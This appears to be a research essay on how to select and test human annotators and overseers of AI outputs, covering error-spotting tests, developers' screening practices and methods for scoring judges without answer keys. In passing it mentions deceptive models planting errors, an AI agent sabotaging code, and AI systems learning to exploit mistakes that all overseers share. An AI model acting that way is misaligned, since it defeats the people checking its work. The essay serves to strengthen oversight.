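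Russell and colleagues tested no model newer than o1-pro, so their result may not hold for the models of late 2026. People who weren't selected for skill at detecting AI text still do badly. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants could not tell AI-written news from human-written news. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such research, describes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

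AI models have become better at detecting AI text. In Russell and colleagues' study, GPT-4o caught at most 78% of AI articles, even with a guide based on the human judges' explanations. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that newer models are much more accurate, and that accuracy across 61 models correlated 0.94 with their general capability. One of them, Sol, costs $27 per 1,000 documents, while five human judges at Russell and colleagues' rate would cost $10,000. An employer who only wants to detect AI text may therefore no longer need to select people to do it.

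### Why these jobs differ from catching lies

In all three jobs, the material being judged contains the evidence. A photo shows the wrong person's features, a knife has a recognisable shape, and a language model's text repeats certain phrases. Short clips of liars contain few such signs.

People can differ in how well they perceive a sign or in whether they know what it means. The airport test mainly measures perception, which Hardmeier and colleagues think training can improve only partly. The judges of AI text relied more on learned signs, which an employer can teach. An employer should therefore select people for the skills that are hard to teach, and test them again after training.

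A flawed AI solution also contains its error, whether or not the error was meant to deceive. A false step in a proof is false however confidently the AI states it. But a judge may need specialist knowledge to recognise the error, and signs of poor quality, such as clumsy wording, may disappear as models improve. A test for overseers should therefore reward finding the error rather than recognising a style.

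### Building an error-spotting test

Such a test needs solutions whose errors someone has already located. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five collections of them. Recchia also led the *Confirmation bias* experiments. The table lists how many sound and flawed items the researchers used to test AI models. The items in the last row are single sentences from longer solutions.

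| Collection | Sound | Flawed | Source of the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 62 | 160 | An AI model's own mistakes on hard questions |
| Graduate-level science | 191 | 191 | Flawed solutions written by experts |
| Mathematics | 95 | 95 | Flawed solutions written by AI |
| Python programming | 316 | 317 | Proposed programs, with AI-written arguments for and against |
| Law, surgery and Lojban | 1,844 | 1,412 | AI solutions that experts checked sentence by sentence |

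The flaws in a test should resemble those that overseers will meet at work. A mathematics test, for instance, should include proofs that appeal to a "standard argument" at the hard step, as many First Proof submissions did. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may differ from those a deceptive model would make. An examiner could also borrow the Berlin police's method and choose errors that AI checkers miss, because the people who catch them would add the most to automated checking.

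About half of the solutions should be sound, as in any test of sensitivity. The science collection has sound and flawed solutions to the same questions, so an examiner can give each candidate one version at random. A candidate who saw both could find the error by comparing them.

Candidates should also point to the error and explain it. A guesser who flags half of the flawed solutions and then picks one of eight steps at random would get credit for about 6% of the errors instead of 50%. This requirement also reveals people who reject a bad solution for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o was nearly as good as other models at telling flawed solutions from sound ones in the science collection, but worse at identifying the error.

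But these tests need a clear answer key. Some of the arguments about Python programs reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and human experts gave the same account of the problem as the answer key in only 26% of these arguments. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of these items are ambiguous. An examiner should drop items on which specialists still disagree after discussion.

An error so subtle that everyone misses it can't show who is the better judge. To shorten their face test, Chow and colleagues dropped most pairs that fewer than half of people had judged correctly, but kept hard ones that good scorers tended to get right. They also used an older image generator because scores on newer faces would have been too close to guessing. The resulting test was reliable but may not measure skill with newer faces well. Gauthier (2026) provides some reassurance in *Hyperrealism in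 AI face detection is context-dependent*, where object recognition also predicted accuracy on faces made by ChatGPT-4o. An examiner of overseers could include errors of varying difficulty and add harder ones as models improve.

Test length is a bigger problem for overseers than for airport screeners. The airport test's 256 images take about 17 minutes, but judging 256 solutions at ten minutes each would take 43 hours. The 33 questions needed for a reliability of 0.5 in the earlier example would still take five and a half hours. Asking for a verdict on every sentence would produce more answers per hour, although answers about the same solution are not independent. A short first round could also remove weak candidates, as in Russell and colleagues' study. Long tests should be split into sessions. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy fell after about 30 items, but participants averaged only about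 two judgments each, so this finding depends on the few who continued.

*FindTheFlaws* is public, so candidates could look up the answers or ask an AI model that has seen them. Even without a leak, a model may do better than the candidate. On the medical collection, the best model identified the error in 80% of flawed solutions, while the one clinician tested identified it in 34%. Cheating is a realistic concern without supervision. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters suspected that AI had written 17.9% of the responses to an online survey. As with reasoning tests, an employer would need new items and supervision.

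*FindTheFlaws* can't show whether such a test would choose better overseers, because it was built to study AI systems and oversight methods. It reports results for only a few human experts, and none for people who checked the science and mathematics collections. It therefore doesn't show how much people differ in this skill, whether their scores would repeat on new items, or whether the test would add anything to a test of subject knowledge.

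Employers could find out whether these tests select better overseers by testing a few hundred qualified applicants and hiring some without regard to their scores, which would avoid range restriction. They could then copy the airports' method by planting known errors in the overseers' ordinary work for several months and comparing how well each overseer caught them with that person's test score.

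## How are people who rate and oversee AI chosen today?

AI developers already test many of the people who rate their models' outputs, but their published tests mostly measure how often a candidate agrees with the developer's researchers. This agreement shows judging skill only if the researchers are right.

### OpenAI's early screening

An early OpenAI project left quality control largely to a contractor. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues hired annotators through the data company Scale AI, which discarded the work of people who did badly on quality-control questions. Scale sometimes also mixed gold questions, which have known answers, into annotators' ordinary work. Annotators had to pick the best of four texts. Their choices matched a researcher's 38% of the time when the task was summarising Reddit posts and 44% of the time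 on another task, compared with 25% for guessing. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, OpenAI's next team blamed low-quality feedback for problems with the summaries.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI screened annotators themselves. The researchers first compared many pairs of summaries and discussed their disagreements. Candidates then judged a shared set of pairs for pay, and for some pairs they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept candidates who reached a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with the researchers, and later fired the lowest performers.

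On the pairs that researchers had judged most often, screened annotators agreed with a researcher 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%, with a margin of error of 4 points). The researchers' disagreement also limits what such a test can measure. If they disagreed only because each made independent mistakes, each was right about 84% of the time. An annotator with perfect judgment would then agree with any one of them only 84% of the time, and could score no higher than someone who shared some of that researcher's mistakes.

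The team also calibrated each annotator's stated confidence by finding the level above which the annotator's choices matched the team's own 80% of the time. Training the reward model only on choices above this level made it less accurate, because the less confident choices still contained some information. Leaving out annotators with poor agreement did not help either.

Screening may be useful despite this result. OpenAI had already removed the worst annotators, and random errors tend to cancel out in a large set of ratings. The test also measured the reward model's accuracy by how well it predicted annotators' choices, so it could not reveal a bias that most annotators shared.

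### InstructGPT's tested and untested annotators

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for it through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. The screening had four parts:

- Candidates flagged text that could arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic, violent or political passages. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement with the researchers.
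- They ranked several AI answers to the same request by overall quality, again with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.
- They wrote answers to sensitive requests, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7. The soft cutoff was 6.
- They said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech about.

OpenAI made the final choice of raters subjectively. The cutoff for rankings may have been harder to reach than it looks, because an average researcher on the 2020 project, who agreed with colleagues 73% of the time, would have narrowly missed it.

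OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the test. These annotators preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the tested group. They agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the tested group.

The comparison is only weak evidence that the screening test made no difference. The tested annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, so the difference in quality was easy to see, and an annotator who saw it could still miss a subtle error. The screening also focused on sensitive content, which appeared in only about 7% of the requests used to train the reward model. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment either, because two people who always choose the longer answer will agree every time.

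Ouyang and colleagues also divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This suggests that the annotators had similar preferences, which could include similar blind spots.

### Anthropic's search for good writers

Anthropic chose people by how they wrote when it collected data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to chat with a model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers read samples of the workers' conversations and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. About 20 people produced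 roughly 80% of the data from this group.

Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better at judging replies. They did not test this, and they set no cutoff for agreement. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, which is about half as far above chance as the 77% in OpenAI's summary project. But the tasks differed, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the 320 comparisons were unusually hard, so we can't tell from the gap which company chose people better.

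Anthropic told the workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Anthropic's reward model also made its worst errors on questions of honesty. In one test, it scored a fluent explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of not knowing the answer. The explanation gave the total number of electors as 270, when there are 538.

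Anthropic's staff had written that explanation, and the reward model had trained only on AI-written replies, so the annotators may not be to blame. Still, the selection process did not test whether people noticed false statements. Including a few replies with planted errors would have tested this.

### Two hundred crowdworkers, twelve recruits

*RLHF Deciphered* lists two standard criteria for screening annotators: agreement with one another and with experts. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) describes in unusual detail what happens when people pass such a test.

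One study recruited 200 workers on Mechanical Turk, all with more than 1,000 completed jobs and an approval rate of at least 99%. An approval rate measures only how often clients accepted a worker's completed work. Yet 62 of the 200 failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select specific answers.

In the first stage, workers judged a summary of each of three articles on six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the article. The researchers compared these judgments with their own, and only 26 people passed by making at most one mistake. In the second stage, which tested stamina rather than accuracy, workers rated another 40 summaries in about an hour, and the 12 who finished passed. One of the 12 submitted most of the work in less time than it would take to read the articles.

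The screening cost $514 in total, or about $43 for each of the 12 people who passed. Eight of them later compared summaries with a reference version. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement for 276 unscreened workers was 0.08.

The recruits' accuracy is much less certain. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their typical score and that of experts was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so they could be good judges or very bad ones. The AI model GPT-4 reached 0.83 on the same questions, although its interval was also wide (0.41 to 0.96). Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a correctness check to the second stage. Statistical methods can sometimes infer people's accuracy from how much they agree, but not when people make the same mistakes.

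### Hiring by profession

By 2025, at least one large developer was recruiting annotators mainly by their field of expertise. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, employed more than 1,000 annotators, whom it called AI tutors. In September 2025, it told some of them to stop their current work and complete a series of tests overnight. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reports that the tests would determine their future roles. The tests covered science, coding, finance and medicine, as well as Grok's "personality and model behaviour".

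In 2025, xAI laid off generalist annotators and announced at about the same time that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. The dismissal email, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), said that the company no longer needed most of its "generalist AI tutor positions". The annotators' main chat channel shrank from more than 1,500 members to just over 1,000.

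The tests may have helped to sort people, but the stated reason for the layoffs was the change in strategy, so the episode is poor evidence that xAI dismissed people for low scores. Tests that staff must finish overnight without supervision would also have the weaknesses of other take-home tests.

xAI then recruited by profession. In March 2026 it was advertising for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). It had also been looking for accountants, scientists and even comedians. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported in June that the company had stopped hiring such professionals for the time being. A few days later, Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described a team that still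 included hundreds of experts.

Hiring a credit analyst to judge answers about loans makes sense, because someone who knows nothing about loans will miss many errors. But the evidence from peer reviewers and passport officers suggests that choosing among credit analysts requires a test. A job title also doesn't show whether someone will check an answer that looks right.

xAI's rivals typically rely on large numbers of contractors supplied by outside firms, according to Bloomberg's report on the hiring pause. This makes their methods harder to see, because the firm that screens the annotators is not the one that publishes the model. Developers and their suppliers disclose little about pass marks, how many gold questions annotators get, or how many errors lead to dismissal.

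The most useful missing information is whether people who did better in screening later made fewer mistakes. The early OpenAI and Anthropic papers don't report this either. A company that uses gold questions could check this with little extra work, because it already has people's scores from both the screening and the gold questions.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Employers can also check whether each annotator's ratings are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used in RLHF do not reflect a real preference. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the AI offered to help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another dataset, someone rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version as 0.

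In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as they do in general.

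Education, age, income, politics and several psychological measures barely predicted this ratio, so an employer could not have found the consistent annotators by reading their CVs. The study included no tests of reasoning or judging skill, so it doesn't show whether those would have predicted it better.

People differed in how inconsistent they were, although traits did not predict this. The study's estimates imply that a person's average ratio across about 23 themes had a reliability of nearly 0.9. That is probably an overestimate, because the same request could count towards several themes, but it suggests that employers could measure consistency.

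The benefit of removing inconsistent people is less clear. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. In their appendix, however, the verdict changed for only 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, or about 11%, when the more consistent half of the annotators voted alone. It changed for 11 requests when the less consistent half voted alone. The 18.6% figure may be the sum of the two results, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Removing half of the annotators at random would also have changed some close verdicts.

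The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all annotators alike makes the combined verdict too permissive.

But their measure can penalise good judgment. A rater who carefully separates mild requests about self-harm from dangerous ones will give varied ratings within that theme and look inconsistent next to someone who rates every mention of self-harm at 90. Removing the careful rater would make the verdicts stricter without making them more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering by consistency improves the reward model.

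Showing people the same item twice is a cleaner test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5% to 8% of each annotator's items should be repeats, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and other items in between. If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time, 20 repeats measure that rate with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. This is precise enough to identify people who answer at random, but not to rank the others. Repeats also can't identify someone who makes the same mistake every time.

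### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether an employer should remove annotators for disagreeing depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how the AI should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

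| Role of annotators | Whom to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this dose of medicine correct? |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know what the public thinks | Is it offensive to repeat a swear word from a song? |
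| Authority for the public | A random, representative sample | Should the chatbot take a position on a political controversy? |

Coyne reads InstructGPT as mainly a case of extension, because its researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases and selected labelers who agreed with them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not with human values in general. Coyne sees Anthropic's project as closer to evidence, because its annotators could decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful.

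A common objection to skill tests is that they select people who resemble the researchers. But when annotators are hired to extend the designers' judgment, the test is meant to select for that resemblance. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to follow a house style needs annotators who understand that style, though it shouldn't then present their verdicts as the view of the public.

The objection is strongest when annotators are meant to represent the public. InstructGPT's test rejected people partly for disagreeing with researchers about which text was sensitive. If the aim had been to learn what different groups find offensive, the test would have removed some of the people whose answers were most informative. In Coyne's view, high agreement is not a sign of quality in such cases, because the public disagrees.

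For questions of fact, whether the objection holds depends on where the answer key comes from. Coyne treats agreement with designers' gold answers as a clear sign that annotators are extending the designers' judgment. Coyne is right when the answer is only the designers' opinion. But if an examiner plants a wrong number in a calculation, a candidate who finds it is right even if every researcher missed it. Tests for overseers should use errors that someone can demonstrate, for example by running the code. Where the key rests on expert opinion, specialists from outside the company should check it.

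Even a fair test of factual judgment can change whose values an AI learns. Suppose 30% of applicants hold some moral view, and 40% of them pass the test, compared with 20% of everyone else. People with that view would make up 46% of those hired. The imbalance does no harm while they check calculations, but it matters if they also decide what is offensive.

Coyne's main recommendation would avoid this problem by having developers split annotation into separate questions and choose people differently for each. A tested group could check facts, while a representative sample judged what is offensive. At present, annotators often answer both kinds of question at once. Under InstructGPT's instructions, annotators judged whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could not tell whose idea of harm to apply. That confusion may explain some of the disagreement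 that developers have treated as a sign of poor work.

Separating questions of fact from questions of value costs more, and some questions can't be separated cleanly. Whether medical advice is harmful, for example, depends on what the medicine does and on how much risk a patient should be free to take. But much of an overseer's work is clearly about facts. Whether an AI agent sabotaged some code does not depend on the values of the person checking it, so an employer can choose that person by skill without deciding whose values should count.

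### What European law requires

The European Union AI Act's oversight rules apply to people who supervise AI systems in high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, not to annotators who help train a model. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

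Article 14 requires a system's design to let overseers understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

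The Act does not specify a degree, test or pass mark for establishing competence, so an organisation could cite a radiologist's licence, a training course or the overseer's measured hit and false-alarm rates. The measured rates would be the most direct evidence, especially of whether the overseer is prone to automation bias. Skill alone would not satisfy the Act, because the overseer also needs the authority to act on a verdict.

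The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

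## Can good judges be found when nobody knows the right answer?

An employer can measure an overseer's hit and false-alarm rates only on outputs whose errors somebody has already found. But oversight matters most for outputs that nobody has managed to check, such as a plan for making a future AI system safe. Researchers in medicine, psychology and forecasting have had the same problem. Most of their solutions compare a judge's answers with other people's, or with the judge's own answers to the same questions at another time, instead of with an answer key.

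### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of people who record patients' details, even when nobody knows the true details. Their method works because accurate people agree with one another more often than inaccurate people do, provided they make their mistakes independently.

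Suppose Hana, Ivan and Jo answer the same yes-or-no questions, and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. Each judge is right more often than not and errs equally often in both directions. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for any pair:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first judge's accuracy − 1) × (2 × second judge's accuracy − 1)

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
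| Hana and Ivan | 68% | 0.36 |
| Hana and Jo | 62% | 0.24 |
| Ivan and Jo | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying Hana's two figures and dividing by the third cancels Ivan's and Jo's terms, leaving the square of Hana's term, 0.36 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 0.36. Her term is therefore 0.6, which means she is right 80% of the time. The same steps, which don't require the examiner to know any of the answers, give 80% for Ivan and 70% for Jo.

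The method works only if judges beat chance, because accuracies of 20%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement. It also needs more data than a test with an answer key. With 100 questions, the standard error of Hana's estimated accuracy is about 8 percentage points, compared with 4 on such a test. She would have to answer about 400 questions to bring the error down to 4 points.

Dawid and Skene's full method can handle more judges, more possible answers and judges who lean towards one verdict. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each judge's error rates from them. It then recalculates how likely each answer is, giving accurate judges more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

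A related method, consensus theory, assumes that people err equally in both directions. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* applied it to readings of elbow X-rays. In 1,200 simulated data sets, the method's estimates remained fairly accurate even when raters favoured one verdict.

### When judges share a mistake

Shared mistakes are much more damaging. Suppose that on four-fifths of the questions, all three judges are now right 80% of the time and still err independently. On the remaining fifth, Hana and Ivan always fall for the same fluent but wrong explanation, while Jo is still right 80% of the time. Hana and Ivan now agree on 74% of all questions, and each agrees with Jo on 58%.

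| Judge | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | 64% | 85% |
| Ivan | 64% | 85% |
| Jo | 80% | 62% |

An employer who trusted these estimates would dismiss the best judge, and with only three judges, the employer could not detect the problem from the figures. A fourth judge would help. Four judges form six pairs, and if only Hana and Ivan shared the mistake, no set of four accuracies would fit all six agreement rates.

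But if all the judges fall for the same explanations, no analysis of their verdicts can reveal it. They would all get a fifth of the questions wrong in the same way, and their verdicts would look the same as if those questions were so easy that everyone got them right. An AI system may also learn to exploit these shared mistakes.

In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) found in simulations that people whose answers converge tend to be more accurate and more competent under a wide range of conditions, as long as their estimates are independent and unbiased. An employer who relies on agreement therefore has to establish independence separately, for example by hiring judges with different training and keeping them apart until they have answered. A few gold questions on suspected weak points would also help.

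### Consistency without an answer key

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed in 2003 to measure a judge much as an engineer would test a thermometer. A good thermometer gives different readings for different temperatures and the same reading for the same temperature. Their index is the ratio of the two kinds of variation:

index = variation between ratings of different items / variation between repeated ratings of the same item

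It is called the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index because the statistician William Cochran had independently suggested a similar ratio for comparing response instruments, according to *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009).

Suppose Kim and Lee each rate three AI answers twice on a ten-point scale. Kim gives them 2 and 3, 5 and 6, and 8 and 9. Lee gives them 4 and 8, 3 and 7, and 6 and 6. Kim's index is 36 and Lee's is about 0.1. Unlike the measure of inconsistency within themes that Ghafouri and colleagues used, this index compares ratings of the same item, so it doesn't penalise a careful rater for treating mild and dangerous requests differently.

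Its weakness is that a judge can consistently apply the wrong standard. Someone who rated answers only by length would score higher than Kim, because an answer's length doesn't change between ratings.

The evidence for the index is mixed. In realistic simulations of air traffic control, controllers with higher scores made fewer errors, such as letting aircraft get too close together. But *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, by Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, found no significant difference in scores among qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students who rated the risk in various weather scenarios. Flight experience was also unrelated to the scores. The index may miss real expertise, or flying may not teach people much about rating risk.

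### Monitoring and paying annotators

Consistency may be more useful for checking whether annotators are paying attention. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who considers some share of the items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. They ask how many items a company must inspect to tell a careful annotator from a careless one.

The usual check is to compare an annotator's choices with an expert's. This works badly for preferences, because two careful people often disagree about which answer is better. Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal check would need 100 to 500 items per annotator on three of four real datasets. It would need far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. They point out that a company that could afford so much expert time might as well have the experts annotate, and would then need a way to assess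 the experts.

Like Ghafouri and colleagues, they suggest giving annotators some items twice instead. Suppose a fully careful annotator repeats the same choice 95% of the time and agrees with an expert 77% of the time, the rate in OpenAI's summary project. For an annotator who is careful with only 80% of the items, those figures fall to 86% and about 72%. To tell the two annotators apart, with a 10% chance of mistaking either one for the other, the company would need about 65 repeated items or about 430 expert checks.

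Liu and colleagues also compared two ways to pay annotators by such a score, a bonus for reaching a threshold and pay that rises in proportion to the score. Either way, the company does somewhat worse than if it could directly observe how carefully annotators work. Checking four times as many items cuts that loss to about a quarter of its size with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with the bonus.

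These results concern effort, which a company can buy, more than skill.

### Scoring people against their peers

Forecasters' accuracy takes months or years to measure because the events have to happen first. In 2017 Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed "proxy scoring", which replaces the missing outcome with an available estimate, such as the crowd's average forecast. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) tested a similar idea in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, scoring people by how close their forecasts were to those of their peers. Small groups, or even single forecasters, chosen this way made later forecasts about as accurate as those of a much larger crowd.

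The mathematics shows why this can work. Let *p* be the probability someone states, *q* the event's true chance and *v* the variance of the crowd's errors. If the crowd is right on average and its errors are unrelated to the forecaster's, then:

expected Brier score = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

expected score against the crowd = (*p* − *q*)² + *v*

Only the first term depends on the forecaster, so both scores rank people in the same order on average. Scoring people against the crowd can even work better than scoring them against actual outcomes, because outcomes are partly luck. Suppose events have a true chance of 70%, and one person says 70% while another says 50%. If the crowd is typically off by 10 points, identifying the better forecaster with the same certainty would take about 20 times as many outcomes as crowd forecasts.

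Scoring judges by their closeness to the crowd penalizes those who know something the crowd doesn't. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, for example, anyone who gave AI a 60% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 would have been far from both groups' forecasts and looked like a terrible forecaster until AI reached that standard. An overseer who was the only one to see a flaw in a proof would have the same problem. Closeness to the crowd is therefore a reasonable way to find competent judges quickly, but a poor way to find exceptional ones.

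Peer prediction uses other people's answers to reward honest work. In a simple version, from a 2013 paper by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, a judge's score is how often they agree with a peer on the same item minus how often their answers match on different items. Two judges who approve everything agree 100% of the time in both cases and score zero. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time on balanced questions agree 68% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, so they score 0.18. But two judges who reject the shorter half of the answers would score 0.50, the highest possible on balanced questions. The method discourages random answers but can reward judges for following the same easy rule.

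Another method can sometimes identify the right answer when most people are wrong. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* attributes it to a team led by the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec. People give their own answer and predict what others will say. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people chose than the group expected.

Suppose 100 referees read a flawed proof. Seventy accept it and expect 10% of the group to reject it. The other 30 see the flaw, realise it is easy to miss, and expect 40% to reject the proof. On average the group expects 19% to reject it, but 30% do, so rejection is surprisingly popular. An employer could then credit those 30 referees with being right. The method can't find a flaw that none of the referees see. In MIT's account of the research, Prelec limits the claim to cases where the crowd has enough information to determine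 the answer.

### When experts are the answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a test of an especially hard judgment, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the answer key consists of researchers' opinions.

Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs. Baig and colleagues built the answer key from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. They limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The table shows how often these preferences matched those of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

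| Preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the test | 77% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but people who were still strongly confident afterwards agreed with outsiders more often. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, so talking seems to have done more than pool their opinions. These comparisons involve a few dozen to a few hundred preferences, and the smaller ones are imprecise.

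The 77% is also a rough figure, and would have been anywhere from 70% to 82% if Baig and colleagues had dropped different pairs to limit repetition. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. One researcher supplied about 40% of the answer key.

The results also do little to identify the best judge among the ten. Before discussion, individual researchers agreed with others 45% to 61% of the time. Each researcher had only 12 to 53 comparisons, so luck alone could produce that spread.

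Baig and colleagues used an AI model to classify 129 of the disagreements by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment might settle. In 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, and there may be no right weighting.

A score on this test therefore measures how well someone predicts these researchers' preferences. As in OpenAI's screening test, mistakes in the answer key limit even a perfect judge's score. The judge would score about 87% if the researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes. If the researchers shared some mistaken beliefs and the key was right for only 70% of the pairs, the judge would score 70% and look worse than the researchers.

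The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others were close to chance. This shows that the models predict the researchers' judgments badly, which is weaker evidence that they judge research badly. Baig and colleagues traced part of the problem to a bias. The instructions said to ignore how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but models often relied on this when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised five models' average score on the 18 such pairs by 17 percentage points.

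### Checking again with more time

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests defining the right answer as the one a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and help avoiding biases. Nobody can run that test, but an employer can approximate it by having a panel spend much longer than the candidates on a sample of cases, then scoring the candidates' quick verdicts against the panel's.

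Giving judges more time can matter a good deal. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that AI had written them. Baig and colleagues concluded that AI can write proposals that researchers rate as comparable to human ones when they review them for up to 30 minutes, and attributed this partly to the limits of such quick reviews.

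Doing the research tests an idea better than more reading does. In 2025 Chenglei Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out an idea written by either an AI or an expert. Once reviewers could see the results, their ratings of the AI's ideas fell more than their ratings of the experts' ideas. An easier substitute is to wait and see how quickly other papers cite the work, as *TastyBench* (2025) does, but fashionable topics also attract citations.

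Scoring judges against results can also show that a judge is better than the experts, which scoring them against expert opinions can't do. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested skill at designing experiments and interpreting their outcomes on eight AI research problems. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so programming ability did not affect the score. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power (2.3 times as efficient, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the test had scored agreement with experts' choices of experiment, the model would have lost marks whenever it made a better choice.

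A slow panel that spends ten hours on each of 33 solutions needs 330 hours in total, but the employer can then give the same test to every candidate. The panel should reach its verdicts without seeing the candidates' answers. It should then reconsider any verdict that a candidate disputes by pointing to a specific error, because the candidate may have found something the panel missed.

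## Does measured skill hold up against a more capable AI?

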